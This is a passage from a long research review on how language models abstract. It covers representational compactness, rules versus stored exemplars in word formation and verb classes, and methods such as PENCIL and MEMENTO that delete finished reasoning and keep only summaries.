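States can also become more orderly while remaining distinct. Nikolaou and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts, each continued with 1,000 different next tokens. Between the first and eleventh of the model's twelve layers, the number of dimensions needed to describe the states fell from about 21 to 16, while the smallest distance between them roughly doubled.

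### Compact categories in models and people

Shani and colleagues looked for a similar compactness in how models group words. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from three 1970s psychology studies in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. For more than 40 models, they clustered the items' vectors by similarity. The clusters agreed fairly well with the human categories, reaching about 0.55 in the best layers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models matched human judgments of typicality less well. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the similarity between an item's vector and its category's vector correlated only weakly with such ratings, below 0.2 for most models.

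To compare compactness, the team gave each grouping the score

L = I(X;C) + β × D

where I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's category C gives about which item it is, D is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group, and β was set to 1. Eight items in two groups of four have an I(X;C) of 1 bit. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories throughout. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compactness, while people keep less compact categories that preserve more meaning and help them reason flexibly.

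The comparison favours the models, because D uses distances between the models' own vectors and the clustering method groups concepts to keep those distances small. Human categories would probably score worse even if people and models organised concepts equally well. The weak match on typicality is better evidence of a difference because it doesn't have this problem. The study also found no correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so tighter groups weren't associated with greater ability. A tight group doesn't have to lose detail, since "robin" and "penguin" can belong to the same cluster and still have different vectors.

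### Detail that is present but idle

All these findings are compatible if abstraction requires only that later computation doesn't depend on the detail. The detail can then remain in the state.

In the earlier example, someone adds up random digits and needs only the last digit of the sum. A machine could do this with a single stored number. After the digits 3, 8 and 6, the sum is 17 and the machine stores 7.000386, with the last digit of the sum at the front and the history starting at the fourth decimal place. If the next digit is 5, the machine adds 5 to 7, keeps the 2 from 12 and appends the 5 to the history, which gives 2.0003865. No two sequences of the same length produce the same number, so the map is injective for sequences of a given length. An exact reading would give the entire history, but a reading to two decimal places would give only the last digit of the sum.

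Another machine could store the same numbers in its states but ignore the 7 and work from the details, adding up the whole history again at every step. Changing the states reveals the difference. If someone replaces the 7 with a 4 before the digit 5 arrives, the machine that uses the 7 answers 9 instead of 2, while the other still answers 2. If someone instead changes the history from 386 to 381, only the machine that adds up the history changes its answer, from 2 to 7. So an observer can't tell from the states alone whether a machine abstracts, because that depends on how the machine uses them.

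Neural networks seem to contain information they don't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models that process nested brackets. To close "( [ ] {" correctly, a model has to identify the most recently opened bracket that is still open, here "{". Classifiers could decode this bracket from the models, along with the nesting depth and a measure of distance. Removing the directions that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the last open bracket ruined it. These are different kinds of intervention, so their effects aren't strictly comparable, and the models may also have held depth and distance in other directions.

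Unused information can also be a sign of failure. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier identified the right answer from the model's final layer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong. The model failed to use information it needed, so it had not abstracted well. A classifier can also miss information that affects a model's answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer states changed the models' answers, even though classifiers could recover little about the count from those states.

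### An experiment on idle detail

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends testing whether a model uses a piece of information by removing or changing it, much as the erasure and substitution tests do. One way to remove it is amnesic probing, which *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises. Researchers find the directions that carry a property, remove them, and compare the effect on behaviour with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Removal is less conclusive for a whole history of digits, because the remaining directions may still distinguish every sequence.

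Swapping complete states avoids this problem. An experimenter could give a model random digits followed by a neutral marker, then block all access to the digits, including their entries in the KV cache. The model's only information about those digits would then be what it had stored at the marker. The experimenter would swap the marker's states, at every layer, between sequences such as 3, 8, 6 and 9, 9, 9, whose sums both end in 7. If the model continues each sum as it did before the swap, whatever digits come next, then the differences between the earlier sequences had no effect on its later results, at least for this task.

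The experiment needs two checks. First, swapping the marker's states between sequences whose sums end in different digits should change the answers accordingly. If it doesn't, either the marker had no influence or the model was relying on the digits themselves. Second, a decoder should recover at least part of the history from the marker's states. Otherwise, the experimenter can't tell whether the model kept the detail without using it or lost it. Li and Webb's substitution resembles the first check, because changing the rule changed the answer, but they didn't test whether the model would behave the same if the words of the example changed and the rule stayed the same.

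To change only the last digit in a state and leave the history alone, an experimenter first has to find where the state holds that digit. This search needs limits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network's states and an algorithm's steps may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions, including injectivity, any network matches any algorithm. One of its experiments achieved a perfect match with language models whose weights were still random. A state that preserves the whole prompt contains enough information for a complicated map to compute the last digit itself, so the experimenter should use a simple map, such as a linear one, and test it on new sequences.

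## Rules or stored examples

A learner that stores every case it has seen can handle a new one by comparing it with the stored cases. Correct behaviour on a new case therefore doesn't show that the learner has a rule. Linguists have long studied this problem with made-up words.

In 1958 Jean Berko showed that children could form the plural of "wug", a word she had invented. They had never heard "wugs", so they couldn't have remembered it. They may have applied a rule for plurals or followed the pattern of similar words they knew, such as "bug", "mug" and "rug".

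An exemplar model is a learner of the second kind. It stores individual cases and has no rule. To choose an ending r for a new word x, it computes, in simplified form,

score(r) = Σ nᵢ × s(x, i)

where the sum runs over the stored words i that take the ending r, s measures how similar two words are, and nᵢ is the weight of each stored word. The ending with the highest score wins. If every nᵢ is 1, the model counts types, which are distinct words. If nᵢ is the number of times the word occurred, the model counts tokens, which here means occurrences and not the text fragments that a language model reads.

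An exemplar model generalises without abstracting, because it uses its stored examples every time instead of replacing them with a rule. But when nearly all similar words behave alike, as with English plurals, its answers match those a rule would give. Only patterns with a good deal of variation can distinguish an exemplar model from a rule.

### Nouns from invented adjectives

English has such a pattern in the endings "-ity" and "-ness", which turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" ("availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) used this variation to study GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on a public dataset, the Pile. They invented 50 adjectives for each of the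 four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. Using 12 prompts, they recorded which of the two nouns GPT-J assigned a higher probability.

They then fitted two simpler learners to the adjectives and nouns in the Pile. One was an exemplar model, and the other infers rules of varying generality from the words and applies the most accurate rule that fits. Each had a version that counts types and one that counts tokens. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each learner chose the same noun as GPT-J, where chance would give 50%.

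| Ending | Invented example | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The evidence comes from the last two rows, where the exemplar model that counts tokens matches GPT-J best. Words like "friquish" don't help distinguish rules from stored examples, because all four learners always choose "-ness" for them. For "pepulative", the rule learner chooses "-ity", following its rule for words in "-tive". The exemplar model compares the word with similar ones such as "manipulative", whose noun "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, against 26 for "manipulativity". When the exemplar model counts tokens, it chooses "-ness", as GPT-J does.

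The advantage is modest, though. For "-ive", the gap of 2.6 points between the best exemplar model and the best rule learner could be due to chance. Even the best learner gives a different answer from GPT-J on about three words in ten, so neither type of model comes close to describing everything GPT-J does.

A second argument concerns real words. If GPT-J made "-ish" nouns purely by rule, it should prefer "-ness" equally strongly for common and rare words, because a rule ignores individual words. Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile and measured

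gap = ln P(noun that occurs) − ln P(noun that doesn't)

For all ten adjective endings in this part of the study, the gap was larger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred at most 10 times. The relative increase was smallest for the most regular endings. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J stores individual nouns and handles none of the endings by rule.

The first conclusion is much safer than the second. Suppose a model had a rule that added 5 to the gap for every "-ish" word, and memory added another 2 for common nouns. The gap would rise from 5 to 7, or by 40%, even though the rule accounted for most of it. For an irregular ending where the rule added only 2, the same contribution from memory would double the gap. A rule combined with memory could therefore produce both the frequency effect and its smaller relative size for regular endings. The result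 does count against theories in which having a rule removes the need to store regular words.

The comparison with people shows that the language models also lack a different kind of abstraction. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. The exemplar model that counts types matched the majority choices best, at 76% for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-J reached 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 only 44% and 40%. Counting types is a small abstraction, because each word counts once, however often it occurs. People seem to do this when they judge new words, while GPT-J and GPT-4 gave too much weight to frequent words. Both models are now old, and the study doesn't show whether current ones do the same.

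### Languages that exist only as instructions

A newer study, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026), argues for the opposite conclusion, but its task is quite different. It described the rules of invented languages in English and gave no examples of correct output. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. The study tests a strong version of the idea, that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a language model does. The rules called for output that such patterns make unlikely.

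The team tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and ran Qwen3 both with and without a mode in which it reasons in text before answering. Each version answered each task 50 times. The tasks fell into three groups.

The story tasks used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In one prompt, the pairs were the building blocks of a new language, and the model had to write a story in that language. The control prompt listed the same pairs, but the model had to write an ordinary English story. If models merely repeated unusual material from the prompt, both prompts should have produced many rare pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, the listed pairs made up a median of 56.6% of all letter pairs when they belonged to the language and 0.2% in the control. The medians were 70.7% and 0.6% for OLMo, and 62.9% and 2.1% for Qwen with reasoning. Because of a copying error, two thirds of the control runs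 used identical wording instead of being spread over three versions, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

The second group called for an extra, irrelevant verb beside each main verb, marked with "-qw". When the instructions also required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less similar in every model. Related verbs normally appear together in English text, so this requirement went against a strong pattern in the models' training data.

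The translation tasks were the hardest. One combined about 15 rules, including two sets of tense endings. In the first set, "-qw" marked the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that used one set in place of the other would get the tense of every verb wrong. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. The other task had about 17 rules and used mostly digits and punctuation, so the answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is the closest match to the right answer, Qwen with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen with reasoning sometimes produced the exact translation.

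Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They say their strongest argument would come from a model trained only to predict text, but Llama, the model closest to that, did poorly. Its use of rare pairs in the invented language was not reliably higher than in the control. The better results come from models with further training, which may have taught them to follow instructions of this kind.

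The study makes a purely surface-based account hard to defend, at least for the stronger models. It doesn't rule out stored examples in general, because a model could compare the meaning of the new instructions with that of other codes and puzzles it has seen. The study also supplied the rules in the prompt, so Qwen only had to apply the one for "-qw", whereas GPT-J had to get the pattern for "cormasive" from its training data. A model might use analogy for GPT-J's task and a rule for Qwen's, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

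### Which comes first in training

Another approach is to watch a model learn. Researchers disagree about whether children first form general categories and then learn the peculiarities of individual words, or first memorise examples and generalise later. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, asked the same question about GPT-2 small, using copies saved at 450 points during training.

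They studied verb classes. "Give" and "sell" belong to a class in which "to the" usually introduces a recipient, whereas with "go" and "walk" it usually introduces a destination. For each verb, they collected real sentences that broke off after the preposition and "the", and averaged GPT-2's predictions for the next word. They compared two verbs' averages, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

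D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is entropy. D is 0 if the predictions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have nothing in common.

Jian and Manning judged that GPT-2 had begun to learn verb classes when verbs were reliably closer to their own class than to the other one, and individual verbs when verbs within a class moved apart. For the 35 verbs like "give" and the 36 like "go", the class difference appeared 50 training steps before the differences within classes. For two smaller classes, with verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both appeared at the same time. Jian and Manning also built a comparison learner that only counted which words occurred near each verb. In that learner, individual verbs moved apart before the classes did. They concluded that GPT-2 tends to learn abstractions first.

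Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, dispute that inference. They simulated learners that keep a separate record for each verb, so nothing learned about "give" affects "sell". The learners have no representation of a class and, unlike Hofmann and colleagues' exemplar model, can't generalise to a new verb by comparing it with old ones. Each simulated verb had 50 favoured words. In one setting, all verbs shared 10 of these, only verbs in the same class shared another 25, and the remaining 15 were unique to each verb.

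The first learner has no noise. Its estimate for a verb v moves steadily from a uniform distribution towards the true one, P_v:

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × P_v

with α rising from near 0 to 1. In 85% of 5,400 runs, the class difference appeared first. In 12% the individual differences came first, mostly where the two simulated classes were hard to tell apart, and in the remaining 3% at least one of the two never appeared. A learner with no classes thus usually produced the order that Jian and Manning took as a sign of abstraction.

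This happens because the two onsets depend on different kinds of test. The class test is relative and passes once at least 10% of verbs are significantly closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances are. The test for individual verbs is absolute and passes only when the average distance within a class exceeds 0.01. While α is small, all distances grow roughly in proportion to α². Suppose the average distance is 0.006 between classes and 0.002 within them. The classes can already pass the relative test, but the distance within them is too small to pass the absolute one. When α doubles, the distances rise to about 0.024 and 0.008, so the second test still fails. It passes only a little later, although both kinds of difference were present in the same proportion from the start.

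The second learner sees one random word at a time for each verb. Its estimate of the probability of a word t is

(count of t + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of words seen with that verb, V is the vocabulary size, here 1,000, and k is a smoothing parameter. A large k makes the learner slow to respond to any single word. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| k | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Same time | Not both detected |
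|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 99.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 98.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 70.3 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |

Suppose two verbs belong to the same class, but the first word seen with one is "family" and the first word seen with the other is "public". If k is 0.001, each estimate immediately gives about half of the probability to that one word, and the distance between the verbs is about 0.34, far above the threshold. If k is 1, each word's probability only rises from 0.001 to about 0.002, and the distance is about 0.0002. The verbs then need many more words to pass the absolute test, and by then the words they share with their class have usually separated the classes. The learner memorises in the same way with either value of k.

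The order of the two onsets therefore can't show whether a learner abstracts. The value of k at which the order changes depends on the simulation. It was around 3 to 5, instead of 0.5, when some verbs were much more frequent than others, as in real text.

Jian and Manning also have evidence that doesn't use a threshold. They tracked the probability that GPT-2 gave each of four nouns after each verb. The curves for "family" stayed similar for longer among verbs like "give" than among other verbs. But this too may not require a class. In the noiseless learner, the probability of "family" rises steadily for every verb that favours it, so those curves would agree perfectly in rank order.

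Houghton and Kapatsinski don't claim that GPT-2 only memorises. Language models can handle invented words, so learners that only memorised would be a poor model of GPT-2. Language models must somehow apply what they learn about some items to others, but the simulations don't establish whether they do so by analogy or by using a rule.

### Whether the choice is well defined

Houghton and Kapatsinski also suggest that the choice between rules and stored examples may be ill-defined for networks with distributed representations, in which the same weights store information about many words. The information about "give" already includes what "give" has in common with "sell", so there may be no separate information about the class of verbs they belong to.

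Whether a noun counts as knowledge of a verb class or of a single verb depends on which verbs we compare. Suppose a learner's record for "give" contains the nouns "people", "family" and "charity", and its record for "sell" contains "people", "family" and "investors". "People" and "family" look like knowledge of the class because both verbs share them, while "charity" looks like knowledge of "give" alone. If the learner then meets "donate", which also goes with "charity", that noun becomes typical of several verbs in the class, although the record for "give" has not changed.

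A learner can also combine the two kinds of knowledge in any proportion. Houghton and Kapatsinski cite evidence that transformers do something like partial pooling, which in its simplest form is

estimate = [n / (n + m)] × the verb's own average + [m / (n + m)] × the class average

where n is the number of times the learner has seen the verb and m sets how much it relies on the class. With m = 20, the verb's own average has a weight of 20% after 5 occurrences and 90% after 180. At no point does the learner switch from a rule to stored examples.

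A learner's reliance on the class can still be measured, because m has a definite value in this formula and a larger m means more reliance on the class. Two learners can also produce identical predictions about "give" and "sell" in different ways. If each verb has its own record, changing the record for "give" leaves "sell" unchanged, whereas changing a component that both verbs share affects both.

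Interventions can reveal this difference. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes activation patching, the kind of swap between prompts that Yang and colleagues used to test for variables. For verb classes, an experimenter could average the states for verbs like "give", subtract the average for verbs like "go", and add the result to the state for "walk", which would be left out of both averages. If the model then predicted recipients after "walk to the" but kept other preferences specific to "walk", class and verb would be at least partly separable. If those preferences always disappeared when the class changed, that would support Houghton and Kapatsinski. Li and Webb's flip rates varied with the training data, which shows that this type of intervention can detect differences of degree within distributed representations.

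A test of reuse would look at how far new learning spreads. An experimenter could train a model on sentences in which "give" and a few similar verbs appear in an invented construction, then check whether it accepts other verbs there. The three kinds of learner predict different results:

| | Similar verb, same class | Dissimilar verb, same class | Verb from another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records | No change | No change | No change |
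| Stored examples compared by similarity | Large change | Small change | Depends on similarity |
| Rule for the class | Large change | Equally large change | No change |

The model's knowledge is more abstract the more evenly the change spreads through the class and the more sharply it stops at the edge of the class. The experimenter would need some verbs that resemble "give" but belong to another class, since otherwise similarity and class membership would predict much the same results. Further training can also disturb a model's behaviour generally, so the experimenter would have to train a control model on the same number of sentences without the new construction.

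If an exemplar model measures similarity almost entirely by whether two verbs share a class, it applies what it learns about some verbs to the rest of the class as evenly as a rule learner would. The two learners then make the same predictions for every verb, so the test can't show which of them the language model resembles.

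## Whether a written conclusion can replace the work behind it

A model has to carry its results through a long solution, whether it applies rules or compares stored examples. Since 2025, several teams have trained models to delete finished stretches of their own working and continue from a short record. The teams do this mainly to save memory and computation, but each system also tests, on a large scale, how well a model does once the detailed work is gone.

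### Deleting finished work in logic puzzles

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, added one step to the usual loop that generates text. Their model learns to write three markers, which open a piece of work, separate the work from its answer, and close the piece. When the closing marker appears, the software applies the rule

C, T, A ⇒ C, A

where C is the text before the opening marker, T is the working and A is the answer. The software deletes T and the three markers. One piece of work can contain others, and the software deletes the innermost finished piece first.

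The paper includes a complete trace for a puzzle with four variables, each true or false. The task is to decide whether, for every choice of x₃ and x₄, some choice of x₁ satisfies eight conditions whatever x₂ is. The model begins with all four variables false. The third condition, "x₃ or x₁", fails, so the model answers "False" and the software deletes the checks. Because x₁ has to work for both values of x₂, this failure rules out x₁ = false. The model answers "False" at that level too, and the software deletes more text. The model then tries x₁ = true, which satisfies every condition for both values of x₂. After six deletions, all that remains of this work is the answer "True" beside the choice of x₃ and x₄. After 25 deletions, the context contains only the final answer, "True".

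In this puzzle, x₂ doesn't occur in any of the eight conditions. Four of the model's eleven rounds of checks repeated a successful round with only x₂ changed, so they were unnecessary. A solver that noticed x₂ was missing could write "x₂ makes no difference" and reuse that result in every later branch of the puzzle. The answer "True" is a running state that settles one branch and doesn't help with the others. But the trace isn't evidence that the model couldn't have noticed, because Yang and colleagues trained it to imitate an algorithm that tries the values in turn.

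The table shows results for the largest puzzles. In SAT, the solver determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. QBF is the type of puzzle in the trace. In Einstein's puzzle, the solver works out from clues who lives in each of five houses and which pet they keep. The lengths are in tokens.

| Puzzle | Accuracy, ordinary chain of thought | Accuracy, PENCIL | Longest text without deletion | Longest text with deletion |
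|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 10 variables | 50% | 100% | 13,804 | 2,507 |
| QBF, 10 variables | 73% | 100% | 151,661 | 649 |
| Einstein's puzzle | 25% | 97% | 151,192 | 3,335 |

The models were tiny, with about 11 million parameters for SAT and QBF and 25 million for Einstein's puzzle, and the team tested them on 100 problems of each kind. The paper's text gives 61% instead of 73% for the ordinary chain of thought on QBF, but PENCIL scores far higher either way. Both methods had a context window of 2,048 tokens, so the ordinary chain of thought lost most of its working on large puzzles. PENCIL's longest texts also exceeded the window on two of the puzzles, though this evidently did little harm to its results. The comparison therefore shows that deletion lets a long computation fit into a small window, but not that a model with room for all its working would reason better by deleting it.

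PENCIL is an unusually clean erasure test. After each deletion, the method recomputes the answer's KV cache entries because the text before the answer has changed. The model can't draw on cached traces of the deleted work, so the written answer has to be enough. However, the puzzles make the test easy to pass, because their algorithms need only the result of a finished branch and the training traces already mark what to keep.

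### How far a running state can go

To describe what the remaining text must preserve, Yang and colleagues define a state function s, which turns a text x into a shorter one. If π(x) is the next token after x, then s has to satisfy three conditions:

π(s(x)) = π(x)

s(x) = s(x′) ⟹ s(x, y) = s(x′, y)

s(s(x)) = s(x)

Under the first, the short text leads to the same next token as the full one. Under the second, two texts with the same short form still have the same short form after any continuation y is added to both. Under the third, shortening a text a second time changes nothing. In the earlier example of adding digits, 3, 8, 6 and 9, 9, 9 both shorten to 7, and the two sums still end in the same digit whatever digits follow. A state function is thus like a sufficient statistic for the rest of a computation.

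The paper proves that a fixed transformer with PENCIL can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. If the machine takes T steps and uses S cells of memory, the transformer needs a number of tokens proportional to T and a context proportional to S. An ordinary chain of thought needs a context proportional to T, which is often much larger than S. In the proof, the model rewrites its text as a short state only when the text is more than twice as long as that state, because rewriting after every token would require copying the whole state T times.

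This result implies that success on hard problems doesn't prove abstraction. A model that segments a problem and keeps a running state can, in principle, solve any problem a computer can solve, without ever forming a reusable result. The shorter context saves memory and reduces the computation per token, but the model still has to generate every step. A reusable result such as "x₂ makes no difference" would reduce the number of steps. The proof also shows only that a suitable transformer exists, which doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

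### How MEMENTO learns to summarise

Other methods apply the same idea to ordinary mathematics and code, where no algorithm specifies what to keep. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes several that restart from text, including InftyThink and the Markovian Thinker, both from 2025. These methods split the reasoning into chunks and train the model to continue from a short text carried over, without the earlier chunk or its KV cache. InftyThink trains only on examples, while the Markovian Thinker also uses reinforcement learning.

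MEMENTO, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, keeps the cached states of its summaries. The team started with 228,000 chains of thought from an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and prepared them in four steps.

1. **Splitting.** A program divides each chain into sentences and joins those that belong together, which reduces the average number of possible boundaries from 397 to 187.
2. **Scoring boundaries.** A version of GPT-5 scores each boundary from 0, in the middle of a thought, to 3, at a major change of direction. In one example, a boundary where the solver starts to suspect an error of interpretation gets a 3, and boundaries inside a calculation get a 0.
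3. **Choosing blocks.** An optimiser selects the boundaries that give the best balance of clear breaks and even blocks.
4. **Summarising.** GPT-5 compresses each block, and another call to it grades the summary out of 10. If the grade is below 8, the grader lists what is missing and the summariser tries again.

For a division into K blocks, the optimiser maximises

(1/K) Σ s_b − 0.5 × σ/μ

where s_b is the score of each chosen boundary, μ is the average block length and σ is the standard deviation of the lengths. No block may have fewer than 200 tokens. Suppose a chain has 3,000 tokens. Cutting it at two boundaries that score 3 might give blocks of 400, 400 and 2,200 tokens, for a total of 1.58. Cutting at boundaries that score 3 and 2.5 might give blocks of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, for a total of 1.79. The optimiser would choose the second division, despite its weaker break.

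The team needed an optimiser because a strong language model failed when they asked it to divide the chains directly, which required comparing many possible divisions of a long text at once. The same kind of model could judge one boundary at a time, so the failure doesn't show that models segment badly in general.

Summarising was also difficult. Only 28% of the first summaries reached the required grade, compared with 92% after feedback. Many first attempts named a method without recording the formulas or intermediate values it needed. For example, one block calculated the probability that two basketball teams would be level after six games. Its first summary reported a plan to use dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller cases. The revised summary gave the recurrence and its starting value. However, the grade depends heavily on whether the summary copies formulas and numbers,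 so a low grade doesn't prove that a solver would have failed with that summary.

In the finished data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194, a compression of about six to one. Kontonis and colleagues then trained existing reasoning models on 31,000 of the examples. In the first stage, a model could attend to everything while it learned the format, and in the second, a mask hid each block as soon as its summary was complete. After training, the model divides and summarises its own reasoning, and the software deletes the finished blocks from the KV cache. The model can then attend only to the question, all the earlier summaries and the current block.

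### How much accuracy survives

The main comparison uses the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard problems with whole-number answers. The team ran most models 64 times on each problem. They also gave a control version of every model the same amount of further training on the original chains, without blocks or summaries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

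| Model | Unmodified | Control | MEMENTO | Largest KV cache, control and MEMENTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8 | 64.7 | 57.3 | 2.59 GB, 1.02 GB |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 14B | 71.7 | 69.8 | 67.6 | 3.04 GB, 1.17 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.2 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 3.83 GB, 1.67 GB |

The control matters because further training can itself make an already strong model less accurate. Qwen3-32B with MEMENTO scored 2.6 points below the unmodified model but only 1.5 below its control, a gap that could be due to chance. Across eleven mathematics competitions, it scored 56.2% against the control's 58.5%, a clear loss. Qwen3-8B with MEMENTO scored 7.4 points below its control on AIME 2026.

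Kontonis and colleagues suggest that larger models manage compressed context better. Across five groups of tests, the smaller Qwen3 model scored an average of about 3.3 points below the control, and the larger one about 1.7 points below. This fits their suggestion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B with MEMENTO to 64.9% on AIME 2026, level with the control's 64.7%. But the control had no reinforcement learning, which might have improved it as well, so the result doesn't show that deleting the work doesn't affect accuracy. When training rewarded only correct answers, the model began to write fewer and longer blocks, so it compressed its work less often and kept the details available for longer. The team had to cap blocks at 7,000 tokens to preserve the memory savings.

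The team attributes the earlier loss to reduced consistency. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the MEMENTO models solved nearly the same problems as the unmodified models. This is a generous criterion, because a problem counts as solved if even one attempt is correct. The result shows that a model can sometimes succeed with the summaries, but the erasure test is whether it does as well as before.

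A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B gives a more direct indication of the loss in accuracy. After learning to reason and then to write blocks and summaries, the model scored 44.7% on AIME 2024 with all its work in view. After further training with finished blocks hidden, it scored 32.7%. However, the version with hidden blocks scored highest on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Summaries may keep enough of the work for some kinds of problems but not others.

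A model can also make up for a poor summary by redoing the work. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-8B with MEMENTO wrote about 31,000 tokens, while the unmodified model wrote 10,000. On another, it wrote 12,000 tokens while the unmodified model wrote 23,000, so using MEMENTO doesn't always lead to longer output.

A trace in the paper shows some of this repetition. The problem is to find the sum of the tenth terms of all integer arithmetic sequences that start at 4 and contain 24 and 34. The first summary already records that the difference between neighbouring terms must be 1, 2, 5 or 10. According to the last summary, the model derived the same four values again before confirming the answer, 178. The model may only have been checking its work, but a trace like this can't show that the model relied on the earlier summary.

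### The same words with different cached states

MEMENTO deletes a block but keeps the summary's KV cache entries. The model computed these entries with the block in view, so they can contain details that the summary's words do not. Kontonis and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the same trained Qwen3-8B in two ways on AIME 2024. In the normal condition, the summary keeps its original entries. In the other, after the model writes each summary, the software discards the cache and reprocesses only the question and the summaries. This leaves the new summary's words unchanged, but its cache entries no longer depend on the deleted block.

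Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. This is the study's most important result for this question because it separates the effect of the written conclusion from the effect of everything else the model kept. The model's success in the normal condition therefore depends on more than the written conclusion.

The experiment used only 30 problems, with 64 runs per problem in the normal condition and eight in the other. The unequal numbers can't plausibly explain the 15.3-point drop, because chance variation across the smaller condition's 240 runs gives a standard error of at most about 3.2 points. But with so few problems, it is uncertain how large the drop would be on others.

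A more serious difficulty is that the model never trained on recomputed summaries. During training, it always computed a summary's states with the block visible. An unfamiliar arrangement can disable a model even when no information is missing, as happened when Aljaafari and colleagues repeated merged vectors. Some of the 15-point drop may therefore come from unfamiliarity. An experimenter could test this by training a second copy with recomputed states from the start. If that copy reached about 66%, the words alone would be enough. If it stayed near 51%, the cached states would be carrying something that the summaries lack. InftyThink and the Markovian Thinker train their models to continue from text, so the ablation doesn't predict how well those methods work.

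The score of 50.8% doesn't measure the value of the summaries either, because the question was still in the context and the model could have solved some problems by starting again. Runs with no summaries, or with summaries of unrelated work, would show how much the right summaries contribute.

### What remains of a deleted block

To see what the cached states contain, the team inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of real reasoning about AIME problems. The summaries didn't mention the passcode. The team then trained a small network to predict the digits from the cached states of different summaries, and the final test used passcodes that weren't in the network's training data. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

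| Summary examined | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Of the first block, written before the passcode | 10% | 10% |
| Of the second block, written with the passcode in view | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Of the third block, written after the passcode's deletion | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The third summary never had access to the passcode, but its states could attend to the second summary, and some of the information passed along that way. The signal is weak. If errors on the five digits were independent, an accuracy of 26.7% per digit would recover the whole passcode about once in 700 attempts. In Qwen3-8B, the network correctly predicted 26.5% of the digits from the last layer but only 10.8% from the fourth, so the information was mostly in the deeper layers.

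The researchers repeated the experiment with a four-layer model they had trained on artificial sequences. They could still detect traces of the deleted digits seven blocks later. The leakage stayed roughly constant during training, while the model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%. The team concludes that the leakage comes from the network's design and that the model doesn't have to learn it.

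The passcode's survival shows that hiding a block doesn't erase all its information. But the passcode had no bearing on the problem, so its survival doesn't show that the model uses such information. The recomputation experiment suggests that the original cached states are useful, but doesn't identify why. They might contain an intermediate value missing from the summary, a more usable form of something already in it, or just a pattern the model was trained to work with. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could leave an important number out of the summary and swap the cached states between blocks that differ only in that number. If the later answer changed with the swap, the model would be using a detail that its written conclusion omitted.

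### Running states and general results in the summaries

Some summaries in the paper's examples are more general than others. In a multiple-choice question about cell biology, the first summary marks option B as a tentative candidate, which is useful only until the model has considered the other options. The recurrence for the basketball series is more general because it covers any number of games and wins.

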